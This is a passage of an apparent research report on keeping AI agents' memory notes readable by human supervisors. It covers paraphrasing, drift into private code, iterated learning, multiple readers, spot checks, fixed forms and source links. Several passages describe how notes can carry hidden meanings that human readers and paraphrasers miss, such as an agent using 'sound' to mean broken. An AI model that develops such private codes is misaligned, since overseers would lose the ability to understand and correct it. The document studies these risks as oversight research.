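|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for display | The rewrite | The original | The original wording |
| Rewriting what a finished agent reads | The rewrite | The rewrite | The original wording |
| Rewriting throughout training | The rewrite | The rewrite | Whatever survives the rewrite |

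In the backup agent's note, "P+ 1wk" meant that Priya allowed the agent to delete old logs for one week only. The paraphraser might misread this and write "Priya gave permission a week ago".

If the rewrite is only for display, the supervisor reads a sentence that the agent never uses. She may think the permission is still open while the agent treats it as expired, or the reverse. The agent's results can't reveal the mistake, because they don't depend on the rewrite. If she corrects the sentence, the agent's behavior doesn't change. The summaries of reasoning that AI companies show their users have the same weakness.

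If the agent also reads the rewrite, the mistake can do harm, because the agent may keep deleting logs next month. But the supervisor and the agent now read the same words, so a correction reaches both. Rewriting may also lose private wording that helped the reader, because the writer learned to write for a reader that saw its drafts directly.

Rewriting throughout training also changes what the writer has reason to learn. Suppose a poker writer can draft either "call the bet on the river" or "cd river", and a reader that sees the draft itself wins 90 percent of the time with either one. Now put a paraphraser in between. It understands the plain draft 98 times in 100 and the shorthand 60 times in 100, and the reader wins only half the time after a wrong rewrite. The expected rewards are

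plain: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.892

shorthand: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.740

These numbers are invented, but they show how training can favour the plain draft without a legibility score. If the paraphraser understood both drafts equally well, the drafts would earn the same reward. The writer might then keep using shorthand in its drafts, but this would matter little because the stored note would still be plain.

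The same arrangement can weaken the pressure from length limits. If the developer counts the tokens in the rewritten note, the writer gains nothing by dropping a word like "that", because the paraphraser puts it back. But the paraphraser can't restore a missing fact, so it would have to guess what Priya allowed if the note were only "Priya OK this week".

The wording of a note can carry information that a human reader doesn't notice, and rewriting the note reduces this. But the paraphraser has to stay fixed during training. If it were also trained on the downstream reward, it would learn to use whatever code the writer and reader were developing.

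None of the trained memory systems described earlier rewrote the writer's notes before passing them to the reader during training, so they provide no evidence on how well this works. The closest evidence is MemoPilot's test, in which the rewritten notes kept 94 percent of their benefit in one game and 88 percent in the other, but they were rewritten after training.

### Rewording a model's reasoning

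Most of the other measurements come from reasoning traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another language model reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time the original model continued from the reworded part to an answer. The paraphrasing model wasn't shown the question, to discourage it from improving the reasoning. Accuracy closely matched that of the original traces on almost every question set.

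The finding is weaker than it looks because reasoning barely helped the model on most of these tasks. It raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but added less than 5 points on six other tasks and lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points on the last. On those six tasks, even a rewording that destroyed the whole benefit would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The model also predates the heavy training on right answers that makes drift a concern today.

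Fabien Roger of Anthropic ran a more demanding test in 2025, described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the paraphrases and another to imitate the originals. Their accuracy was very close on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A comment under the post implies a gap of roughly 1.4 points. According to the same comment, removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, so the model did depend on its traces in this test.

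Roger's experiment doesn't test a paraphraser inside the training loop. The copies learned by imitation, not from rewards, and no paraphraser was present when they were tested. Roger also notes that the paraphrasing may have changed the wording too little, or in a way that left some of the original patterns intact. When he cut the traces into pieces and had the model paraphrase each piece separately, the style became less consistent and accuracy was slightly lower. He says the real gap is slightly larger than the one he measured, because he didn't remove paraphrases whose length had changed by more than 25 percent, as he had with the others.

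He briefly tried rewording each paragraph while the model was still reasoning. Asking the model to put its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7 percent, so he couldn't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of interrupting the model. This should be less of a problem for notes, because the software can rewrite a finished note between steps without interrupting the model's reasoning.

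Rewording also seems to do little harm when the reader is a monitor. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models that search the record of an agent's run for the step where it went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 then found the right step in 62.5 percent of them, compared with 61.1 percent before, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 58.9 percent, compared with 58.6. Both changes are within the margins of error of 3 to 4 points.

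When rewording does lower a score, the reader may be sensitive to phrasing in general. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded school science questions, which contained no private code, and two models with about 7 billion parameters lost as much as 10 points of accuracy. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), most changes were much smaller. Gemma3-12B's score on an exam benchmark, for instance, fell from 56.7 percent to 55.5 or 54.3, depending on the method of paraphrasing. The same sensitivity could account for part of MemoPilot's loss in poker. Paraphrasing notes written by human experts and measuring the loss would help to test this.

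### Meanings that survive a paraphrase

A paraphraser works from the words it is given. If a coding agent has come to call broken modules "sound", the paraphraser will turn "the payment module is sound" into something like "the payment module works properly", which is fluent but just as false.

The consequences depend on how the reader was trained. A reader that learned the swapped meaning from the writer's own drafts may take "works properly" in its ordinary sense and build on a broken module. The agent then performs worse, which at least gives the developer a sign that something is wrong. A reader trained on rewritten notes could have learned to repair any module described as one that "works properly". The swap would survive because the paraphraser consistently describes working and broken modules differently. Varying the paraphraser's wording would make this harder but not impossible,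 since the reader would have to learn reversed meanings for many phrases. A fixed reader that already uses English normally is better protection against this fault.

Extra meanings attached to true statements are even harder to remove by rewriting. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, yet the trained reader picked the right one. Rewriting the message as "Mike is wearing a hat" would still single out the hat from everything else in the scene, and the reader may be responding to that choice.

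If the paraphraser were given the original record, it could detect that the payment module is broken. But it would then be adding and removing content by its own judgement, and the stored note would no longer show what the original writer had concluded. Lanham and colleagues kept the question from their paraphraser for a similar reason.

### Damage to numbers and to doubt

A paraphraser can also spoil an accurate note. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a model paraphrased 400 questions under instructions to preserve every number and name. In 13 of the paraphrases (3.25 percent), the numbers didn't match the original. The paper also describes a paraphrase that replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3". The subtraction is right, but a later reader can't tell how many pen pals there were at the start.

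Software can prevent much of this by copying file paths, figures, commands and code into the new note unchanged, and rejecting any rewrite in which one is missing. But the copied parts don't get any plainer, so any private abbreviations the agent put into file names would remain.

Changes in how certain a statement sounds are more common, and software can't catch them by comparing strings. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model compared each paraphrase with its original and judged that certainty had changed in 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 percent of the medical ones. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on an X-ray, and the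 paraphrase gave it as the cause.

These rates are probably less exact than they look, because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. However, the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical annotator did. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

Roger's published examples contain the same fault, although he doesn't discuss it. In one trace, Claude correctly works out that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2 and then writes, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase changes this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation," perhaps because Roger had told the paraphraser to standardise the style. The mistake does little harm in a maths trace, since the model checks the calculation anyway, but it could do a great deal in an agent's notes. The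 Doom note described the 4 MB setting as possibly too small, and a paraphrase that dropped "possibly" would read better but mislead both the supervisor and the agent.

### Rewriting a note that has already been rewritten

An agent that updates its notes writes each version from the previous one, so small losses add up. If a detail has a 98 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the other rewrites, it has a 67 percent chance of surviving 20 rewrites and a 36 percent chance of surviving 50.

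Whether real losses grow like this depends on the material. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but the change in medical sentences kept growing, and the share that a Claude 4.5 model had made more certain rose from 20 to 40 percent. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion also builds up over repeated translation, often faster when several different models are used. A paraphraser from another company would add another model to the chain.

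*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage to whole documents by asking a model to make a complicated change, such as splitting an account book into separate files by type of expense, and then to reverse it. A perfect model would return the original. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the originals after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The errors were few but severe, so a supervisor who spot-checked a document could easily miss them.

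Those edits are much harder than a paraphrase, and newer models may do better. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code with almost no loss, but the models did badly on ordinary prose and unusual formats such as musical notation. The parts of a note written in a common programming language may therefore be safer to rewrite than the sentences around them.

Zhang and colleagues, whose visual-puzzle experiment showed that repeated updating damages notes, also compared several ways of updating a memory. They gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order each time and varied only which changes it could make to its written lessons.

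| What the model may do with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add new ones, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but never edit | 64.0% |
| Only add new ones, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

They call rewriting existing lessons the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones does at least as much damage. Forbidding rewriting gained 7 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. Putting a note into plain words is a smaller change than drawing lessons from experience, so paraphrasing alone should do less damage. Still, the table suggests it is sensible to paraphrase each new entry in a lasting file once, separately from the rest, and then leave it unchanged.

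Better models still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models full control over their own memory files for 400 steps. All four scored higher with memory at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from their best scores. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished 10 points below theirs.

Working summaries can't follow the rule of paraphrasing only once, because each compaction condenses the previous summary. Adding a paraphraser doubles the number of rewrites. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, had a small model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document and repeatedly replace its memory with a summary. At the end, the model recalled between 33 and 56 percent of 12 facts, and it did worst when it had summarised most often. When the software kept the original text and looked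 up the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95 percent. A stronger model would presumably lose fewer facts per summary, but it couldn't recover those it lost.

Plain wording can also push facts out of a note by taking up more room. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's loyalty to a skincare brand, through successive summaries by the model gpt-6-luna. The fact was at word 136 of 340 in session 8 and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30, with its wording almost unchanged. The next five summaries were over the word limit, so the software cut off the ends, and the fact was lost. If a paraphraser turns shorthand into full sentences under the same limit, the cuts will start sooner.

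### The running cost

How much computation a second model adds by paraphrasing notes depends on how often the agent writes them. Composer condensed more than 100,000 tokens of work into a note of about 1,000. The second model would read that note and write another of similar length, adding about 2 percent to the tokens processed. MemAgent replaces a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after every 5,000 tokens of reading, so paraphrasing each version would roughly double the amount of text the system generates.

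Rewriting notes may also make the agent wait. Colaco and Lahjouji recommend that systems reorganise memory in the background, because a model call mid-task uses up some of the savings from a shorter memory. Working in the background is easy for files the agent won't open until the next day, but during compaction the agent can't continue until the rewritten summary is ready. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this conflict between speed and safety a basic trade-off in agent memory, though they don't measure it.

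Rewriting adds the most calls during training, which involves many updates. One MemoPilot update uses 16 parallel episodes with two notes each, so it would need 32 rewrites. Each rewrite also adds noise to the reward, since a good draft can get a bad paraphrase, and training may need more episodes to identify the better drafts. A smaller paraphraser would use less compute, but it may not paraphrase well enough. According to a comment under Roger's post, Claude 3.5 Haiku would hardly paraphrase long texts, which is why the experiments used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

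## Keeping notes tied to human language and human readers

A paraphraser changes a note after the writer produces it. Developers can also keep training the writer on human text, or give its notes to several readers, including people. They can require each note to have a fixed form and a link to the record behind it. Researchers have tested the training methods mainly on small networks. They have tested fixed forms and links on current models, but usually to see whether agents perform better, not whether people understand the notes better.

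### Human text alongside the task

In Facebook's negotiation study, the model went back to imitating people once after every four reinforcement updates. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared several schedules for such mixtures. In the simplest mixture, each update lowers a combined loss:

loss = task loss + α × average of −log π(human text)

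Here π is the model's probability and α sets how much the human text counts. The second term is closely related to Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift, because

KL(P‖π) = average of log P(t) − average of log π(t), over human texts t

Training can't change the first average, so a model that gets better at imitating human text drifts less by this measure, at least on the kinds of prompts the text covers. The measure's weakness carries over too, because a model that sometimes produces gibberish is penalized very little.

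Lowe and colleagues trained small networks on two games. In the first, the writing network described objects in a made-up language that stood in for a human one. In the second, it described a picture in English, and the reading network had to pick that picture out of ten.

In a simplified game, agents had to learn some words from human examples before they started playing. Agents that did so gave sensible meanings to the remaining words as they played. Those that played first settled on their own code, and later examples corrected only the words they covered. This left different words with the same meaning, and the agents could no longer do the task.

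Training on human text only at the start wasn't enough either. In the picture game, learning from captions and then only playing worked much worse than alternating between the two. Each round of play usually lowered the reader's score on English captions, but the next round of captions raised it again, and the score improved over the whole run. These scores measure how well the reader understood human language, but not how well people understood the writer.

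### Seeded iterated learning

*Iterated learning* comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Learners who hear only a limited number of examples pick up regular patterns more easily than oddities, so the oddities tend to die out. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, turned this into a training method for agents that already know a human language:

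1. Copy the current writer and reader. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task.
3. Have the teacher writer produce messages for many inputs, always choosing the most likely next word.
4. Train the student writer to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
5. Keep the student writer fixed while the student reader learns to use its messages.
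6. Discard the teachers and repeat from step 1 with the improved students.

The researchers tested the method on the translation game from French through English to German. Each cycle had 4,000 steps of task training but only 200 steps of imitation. In each new cycle, the student continued from where it had left off. When the researchers reset it to the original model instead, its task score soon stopped rising.

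The next table compares this method with mixed training. "English" and "German" are BLEU scores, and the last column shows how often a separate model picked the right picture out of 20 using the English message. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Lee, Cho and Kiela for the same game, because the training algorithms differ.

| Training | German | English | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
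| None beyond ordinary translation | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Only the second network learns | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Task and human text, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Task and human text, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Task and human text, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Adding human text to the training, with a suitable weight, kept the English intact without lowering the German score. A weight of α = 5 lowered the German score by about 2.5 points compared with training on the task alone. Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and needed no such weight, although the researchers had to tune the length of each phase.

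The brief imitation seems to filter out some of the drift, since after most cycles a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's. But the method slows drift only while it is running. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising.

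Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. With the French original in view, participants preferred seeded iterated learning to task training alone in 88 percent of comparisons, but preferred human captions to seeded iterated learning in 77 percent. The study was too small to rank seeded iterated learning against mixed training, and participants did not have to use the sentences for anything. All the methods still had trouble with rare words. For a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The same problem could affect agents' notes, which are full of rare words such as file names.

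### What goes wrong with each method

The table records each method at its best German score, so it doesn't show a later failure. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, reports longer training runs. With mixed training, the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The collapse began when the updates from the task and the human text started to pull the model in opposite directions. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the task score.

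The likely cause is a mismatch between the human examples, which came from a general translation collection, and the task, which used picture captions. A developer who mixed encyclopedia articles into the training for a coding agent's notes might have the same problem.

Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its writer gave much lower probabilities to the translations people had written. The writer's sentences were fluent, yet by Sullivan and Koller's measure it had drifted further than the writer with mixed training. This may be because the student is trained only on its teacher's most likely wording for each input and so loses the other ways people would express the same thing.

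The researchers then combined the methods by training the teachers on both the task and human text before the students imitated them. The combination avoided the collapse, had the best English score and matched the others on German. It also gave human translations higher probabilities than seeded iterated learning did, but lower ones than mixed training did.

A run of 200,000 steps took 17 hours with task training alone. Seeded iterated learning took 18 hours, about 6 percent longer, while mixed training and the combination each took 24 hours, about 41 percent longer.

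These results are from 2020, and the translation networks were tiny compared with current models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies iterated learning to two language models with 7 billion parameters, but its purpose is to study how models deteriorate when they train on their own output. Each generation learns from text that the previous one wrote, and no task pulls the language away from English. None of the trained memory systems described earlier uses seeded iterated learning, so its effect on notes is unknown.

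It may also do little against some kinds of drift. A student that imitates only briefly is likely to miss repeated words and stray symbols because they are irregular. But a teacher that always calls broken modules "sound" follows a regular rule. The student would tend to keep the word's usual meaning at first, but it could pick up some of the new meaning in each cycle.

### Notes that several readers have to use

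A private code is useful only with a reader that knows it. Suppose a coded note lets the writer's usual reader succeed 95 percent of the time, while any other reader succeeds 50 percent of the time. A plain note gives every reader a 90 percent chance. If the usual reader gets a share p of the notes, the code earns more only when

0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) > 0.90, which means p > 0.89

With these invented numbers, plain notes do better when more than one note in nine goes to an outside reader. This only works if the outside readers don't learn along with the writer, because otherwise they could all pick up the same code.

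Sullivan and Koller's experiment gives some reason to expect this to work. Separate training runs of the same model drifted in different directions, so even a model from another run would find much of the private wording unfamiliar. They conclude that the direction of drift is unpredictable, which also makes several separately trained readers unlikely to share the same oddities.

Lowe and colleagues tried a related approach with 50 pairs of agents that differed only in their random starting points. In the picture game, agents' results varied with partners from other pairs and were slightly better with their own. The researchers then trained a single student to reproduce the choices of the whole group, and it understood English captions better than an agent from one pair did. Having all 50 agents vote worked even better but required running all of them.

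The same experiment shows that agreement among models isn't enough, because a student can learn what a group of models has in common without learning what people would understand. The researchers trained one group on 1,000 human captions at the start and another on 10,000. Students of both groups could work with new agents from their own group, but the student of the 10,000-caption group did much better with English.

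Large models also share habits that most people don't. All the models that Zhu and colleagues tested could read GPT-5.4's dense encodings, while students struggled with such encodings. Adding more models as readers would not have discouraged that shorthand and could even have encouraged it, since symbols and abbreviations from public text are familiar to every large model.

A weaker reader is a somewhat better stand-in for a person, because it gets less out of dense text. In work on reasoning and maths solutions, training against a weaker reader has lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. No one has measured the effect for memory notes. If every note had to serve four readers during training, the readers would use about four times as much computation.

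### Asking people to read the notes

Only human readers can show directly whether people understand a note. But they are slow, so developers need to choose what to have them read.

*Spot checks* are good for noticing that a writer's language has changed. If 2 percent of notes have a fault that a supervisor would recognise, the chance that she finds at least one among n randomly chosen notes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

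Her chance of finding at least one faulty note is 64 percent if she reads 50 notes and 95 percent if she reads 149. At a minute per note, 149 notes take about two and a half hours. If she recognises only half of the faulty notes, she needs to read 299 for the same 95 percent chance. Spot checks are much worse at catching one particular note. If she reads 149 notes from a store of 1,000, she has about a 15 percent chance of reading the one that wrongly extends Priya's permission.

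Supervisors' corrections also provide human-written text about the agent's own work, so mixing the rewritten notes into training should reduce the mismatch that seems to have caused the collapse in the translation game. But a few hundred corrections may be too few, and the model could memorise them. The developer would also have to check that each correction has the intended effect on the agent that reads it.

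*Approval* suits notes that will affect many later tasks, such as permissions, safety limits and general rules. The agent could set aside a proposed note and act on it only after a person accepts it. Approval is less practical for the summary an agent needs to continue working, because the agent would have to stop until someone answered. Lam and colleagues propose a similar checkpoint, in which software compares each change with trusted facts before it enters lasting memory. They describe a design but report no experiment.

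People can also approve words instead of whole notes. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, suggest a project dictionary for shortened text. When a term's meaning is unclear, a model proposes one and a person or a test confirms it. Each entry includes examples of correct and incorrect use. For the poker notes, someone would need to approve "cd" only once, and every supervisor could then look it up. The dictionary wouldn't reveal that an ordinary word such as "sound" had changed meaning, because nobody would think to look it up.

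A *handover test* is more demanding. An engineer takes over an unfinished task with only the agent's notes, and a fresh copy of the agent does the same. If both fail, the notes are probably missing something. If the agent succeeds and an equally capable engineer doesn't, the notes may contain information that only the agent can use. Giving a second engineer the full record helps rule out that the task is too hard for a person. The first engineer can also report where she guessed, which shows which wording caused trouble.

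Trukhina and Vashkelis describe a version of the test that takes less work. An independent reader sees only the shortened text and lists every requirement it can find, and the tester then counts missing, altered and invented requirements. They did not run this test. They intended the reader to be a model, but a person could do it too.

Little is known about how much work it takes people to review these notes. Studies of systems such as WikiTrace and BetaMem, described below, report how well agents perform, but not how long a person takes to review a note or what share of the errors they catch. The 45 seconds that OpenAI's contractors had for each maths solution are a poor guide to review time, because notes are harder to check. Clear wording doesn't guarantee good review, since Liang and colleagues found that how broad a permission looked didn't predict how much harm followed.

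### Fixed forms

A form with required fields makes some omissions visible. The backup agent's note might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Nightly backup failed twice because the disk was full |
| Done | Deleted the oldest log files |
| Permission | From Priya, for this week only |
| If it fails again | Ask Priya before deleting anything else |
| Source | Messages from Priya on Monday |

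The short version, "Priya OK this week", did not show whether the permission would expire. A supervisor who saw it in the permission field would at least know what was missing, and software could reject an entry without an end date.

Trukhina and Vashkelis compared five formats in a small pilot. They took five requests or conversations, such as the plans for a trip to Lisbon, and listed 12 to 15 things in each that a later answer would have to respect. They then rewrote each request or conversation in every format and counted how many of those things remained.

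| Format | Length compared with the original | Required items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Short free prose | 68% shorter | 61% |
| Structured prose | 24% shorter | 100% |
| JSON, a common data format | 29% longer | 100% |
| Compact notation | 22% shorter | 100% |
| Minimal notation | 42% shorter | 94% |

The example of a short prose summary for the Lisbon trip reads well but omits that the traveller doesn't want a rental car, so an agent that relied on it could book one.

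Structured prose saved slightly more than the compact notation and kept just as much, so there was no benefit to inventing a notation here. Even the minimal notation's savings are uncertain, because the researchers counted words and punctuation marks instead of tokens. One of their minimal examples has 62 units by that count but 74 tokens under two OpenAI tokenizers.

The pilot measures how complete the notes are, not how easily people can read them. The same two people chose the required items, wrote every version and scored the results, and they caution against treating the perfect scores as evidence of reliability. The free prose was also less than half as long as the structured prose. Longer free prose might have kept everything, so the pilot doesn't show that form alone caused the difference.

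Forms can help the agent as well. MemoPilot's writer did better with three fixed parts than with free-form notes. But a field can hold a misleading word as easily as a sentence can. "Payment module: sound" is a valid entry even if the writer uses "sound" to mean broken.

### Rules for accepting a note

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further in *BetaMem*, a memory for robots, which have to remember where things are and who moved them. They train a model to follow a "write contract", a set of rules about both form and content. Checks on form cover things like required fields, identifiers and value types. Checks on content compare a proposed record with the original observations to look for unsupported claims, omissions and errors about time.

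Each record gives the time of the observation, the period for which the fact holds, its sources, and a status such as observed, inferred, conflicting or stale. Because doubt is recorded in its own field, a later rewrite is less likely to turn "may" into "is". When a fact changes, the system revises the record but keeps its history. A general rule, such as where a key is usually kept, needs support from separate episodes.

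The training reward is also unusual because it depends on whether the records cover the original observations correctly and follow the rules, not on how well a later task goes. Private wording that helps a later reader earns no extra reward. Liu and colleagues did not compare this reward with one based on later task performance, so its effect on language drift is untested.

On 20 test clips, training raised the share of the model's output that passed the contract from 50.9 to 86.2 percent. The number of tokens generated per stored action fell from 224 to 118, partly because the system had to discard less output. So a strict format need not require more tokens once a model is trained. However, the pass rate measures compliance with the contract. One common failure before training was writing a time as text instead of a number, which wouldn't have bothered a human reader.

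### Links from a note to its record

A readable note can still be wrong, and a link lets the reader check. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested this with a system called WikiTrace. It has three connected layers:

- short lessons, each of which gives the advice, when it applies, and whether it came from a success or a failure
- an account of why the earlier attempt succeeded or failed
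- the unaltered record of that attempt.

The system handles each attempt separately, writes at most three lessons from it, and never edits them afterwards. This avoids the repeated rewriting that did so much damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An agent with a new task sees all the lessons. It is instructed to open the source when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt.

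Records of an agent's past attempts help people find wrong lessons in its notes. In a simulated household, for example, a different memory system had stored the rule that a task involving a lamp and an object is complete once the object lies beside the lit lamp. An agent asked to look at a vase under a lamp followed the rule and stopped too early. Anyone could read the rule, but a reader needed the record of an attempt behind it to see that it was false. In that attempt, the lamp was on and a pencil lay beside it for several turns, but the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

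The researchers compared WikiTrace with other systems on eight sets of tasks, including doing household chores, running science experiments and using everyday apps. "Newly failed" is the share of tasks that the agent usually solves without memory but failed in the test.

| Memory | Average score | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Best existing system tested | 81.7 | – |
| The same lessons without sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
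| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7 percent for an agent without memory comes from rerunning it and reflects chance differences between runs. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. With a second model and three of the task sets, WikiTrace led the lessons alone by a smaller margin, 92.7 to 90.9.

Some of the improvement probably didn't come from reading the sources. On the household, science and crafting tasks, WikiTrace also beat the lessons alone in runs where the agent never opened a source. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to question them may have made it more selective. The clearest sign that the sources themselves helped is that WikiTrace's lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent got stuck and looked for a specific fact.

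BetaMem's results support the same conclusion. It stores short summaries of speech with links to the exact words. Without the linked words, its accuracy on a test of robot memory fell from 48.1 to 38.6 percent.

Both results concern accuracy, and neither study gave the links to people. A supervisor could follow them as the agent does, and they would probably save her time, since she could check one doubtful line without searching through a whole day's work. But a link works only while the record it points to exists. BetaMem has limited archive space, and deleting an image or recording to save space means no one can check the note against it.

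Links can also expose some changes of meaning. If a note describes the payment module as "sound" but the linked test log shows it crashing, the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the note or the word. A link is less useful when a true sentence has acquired an extra meaning. The picture would confirm that Mike has a hat, but the supervisor would have to watch what the agent did next to learn what else the sentence meant to it.
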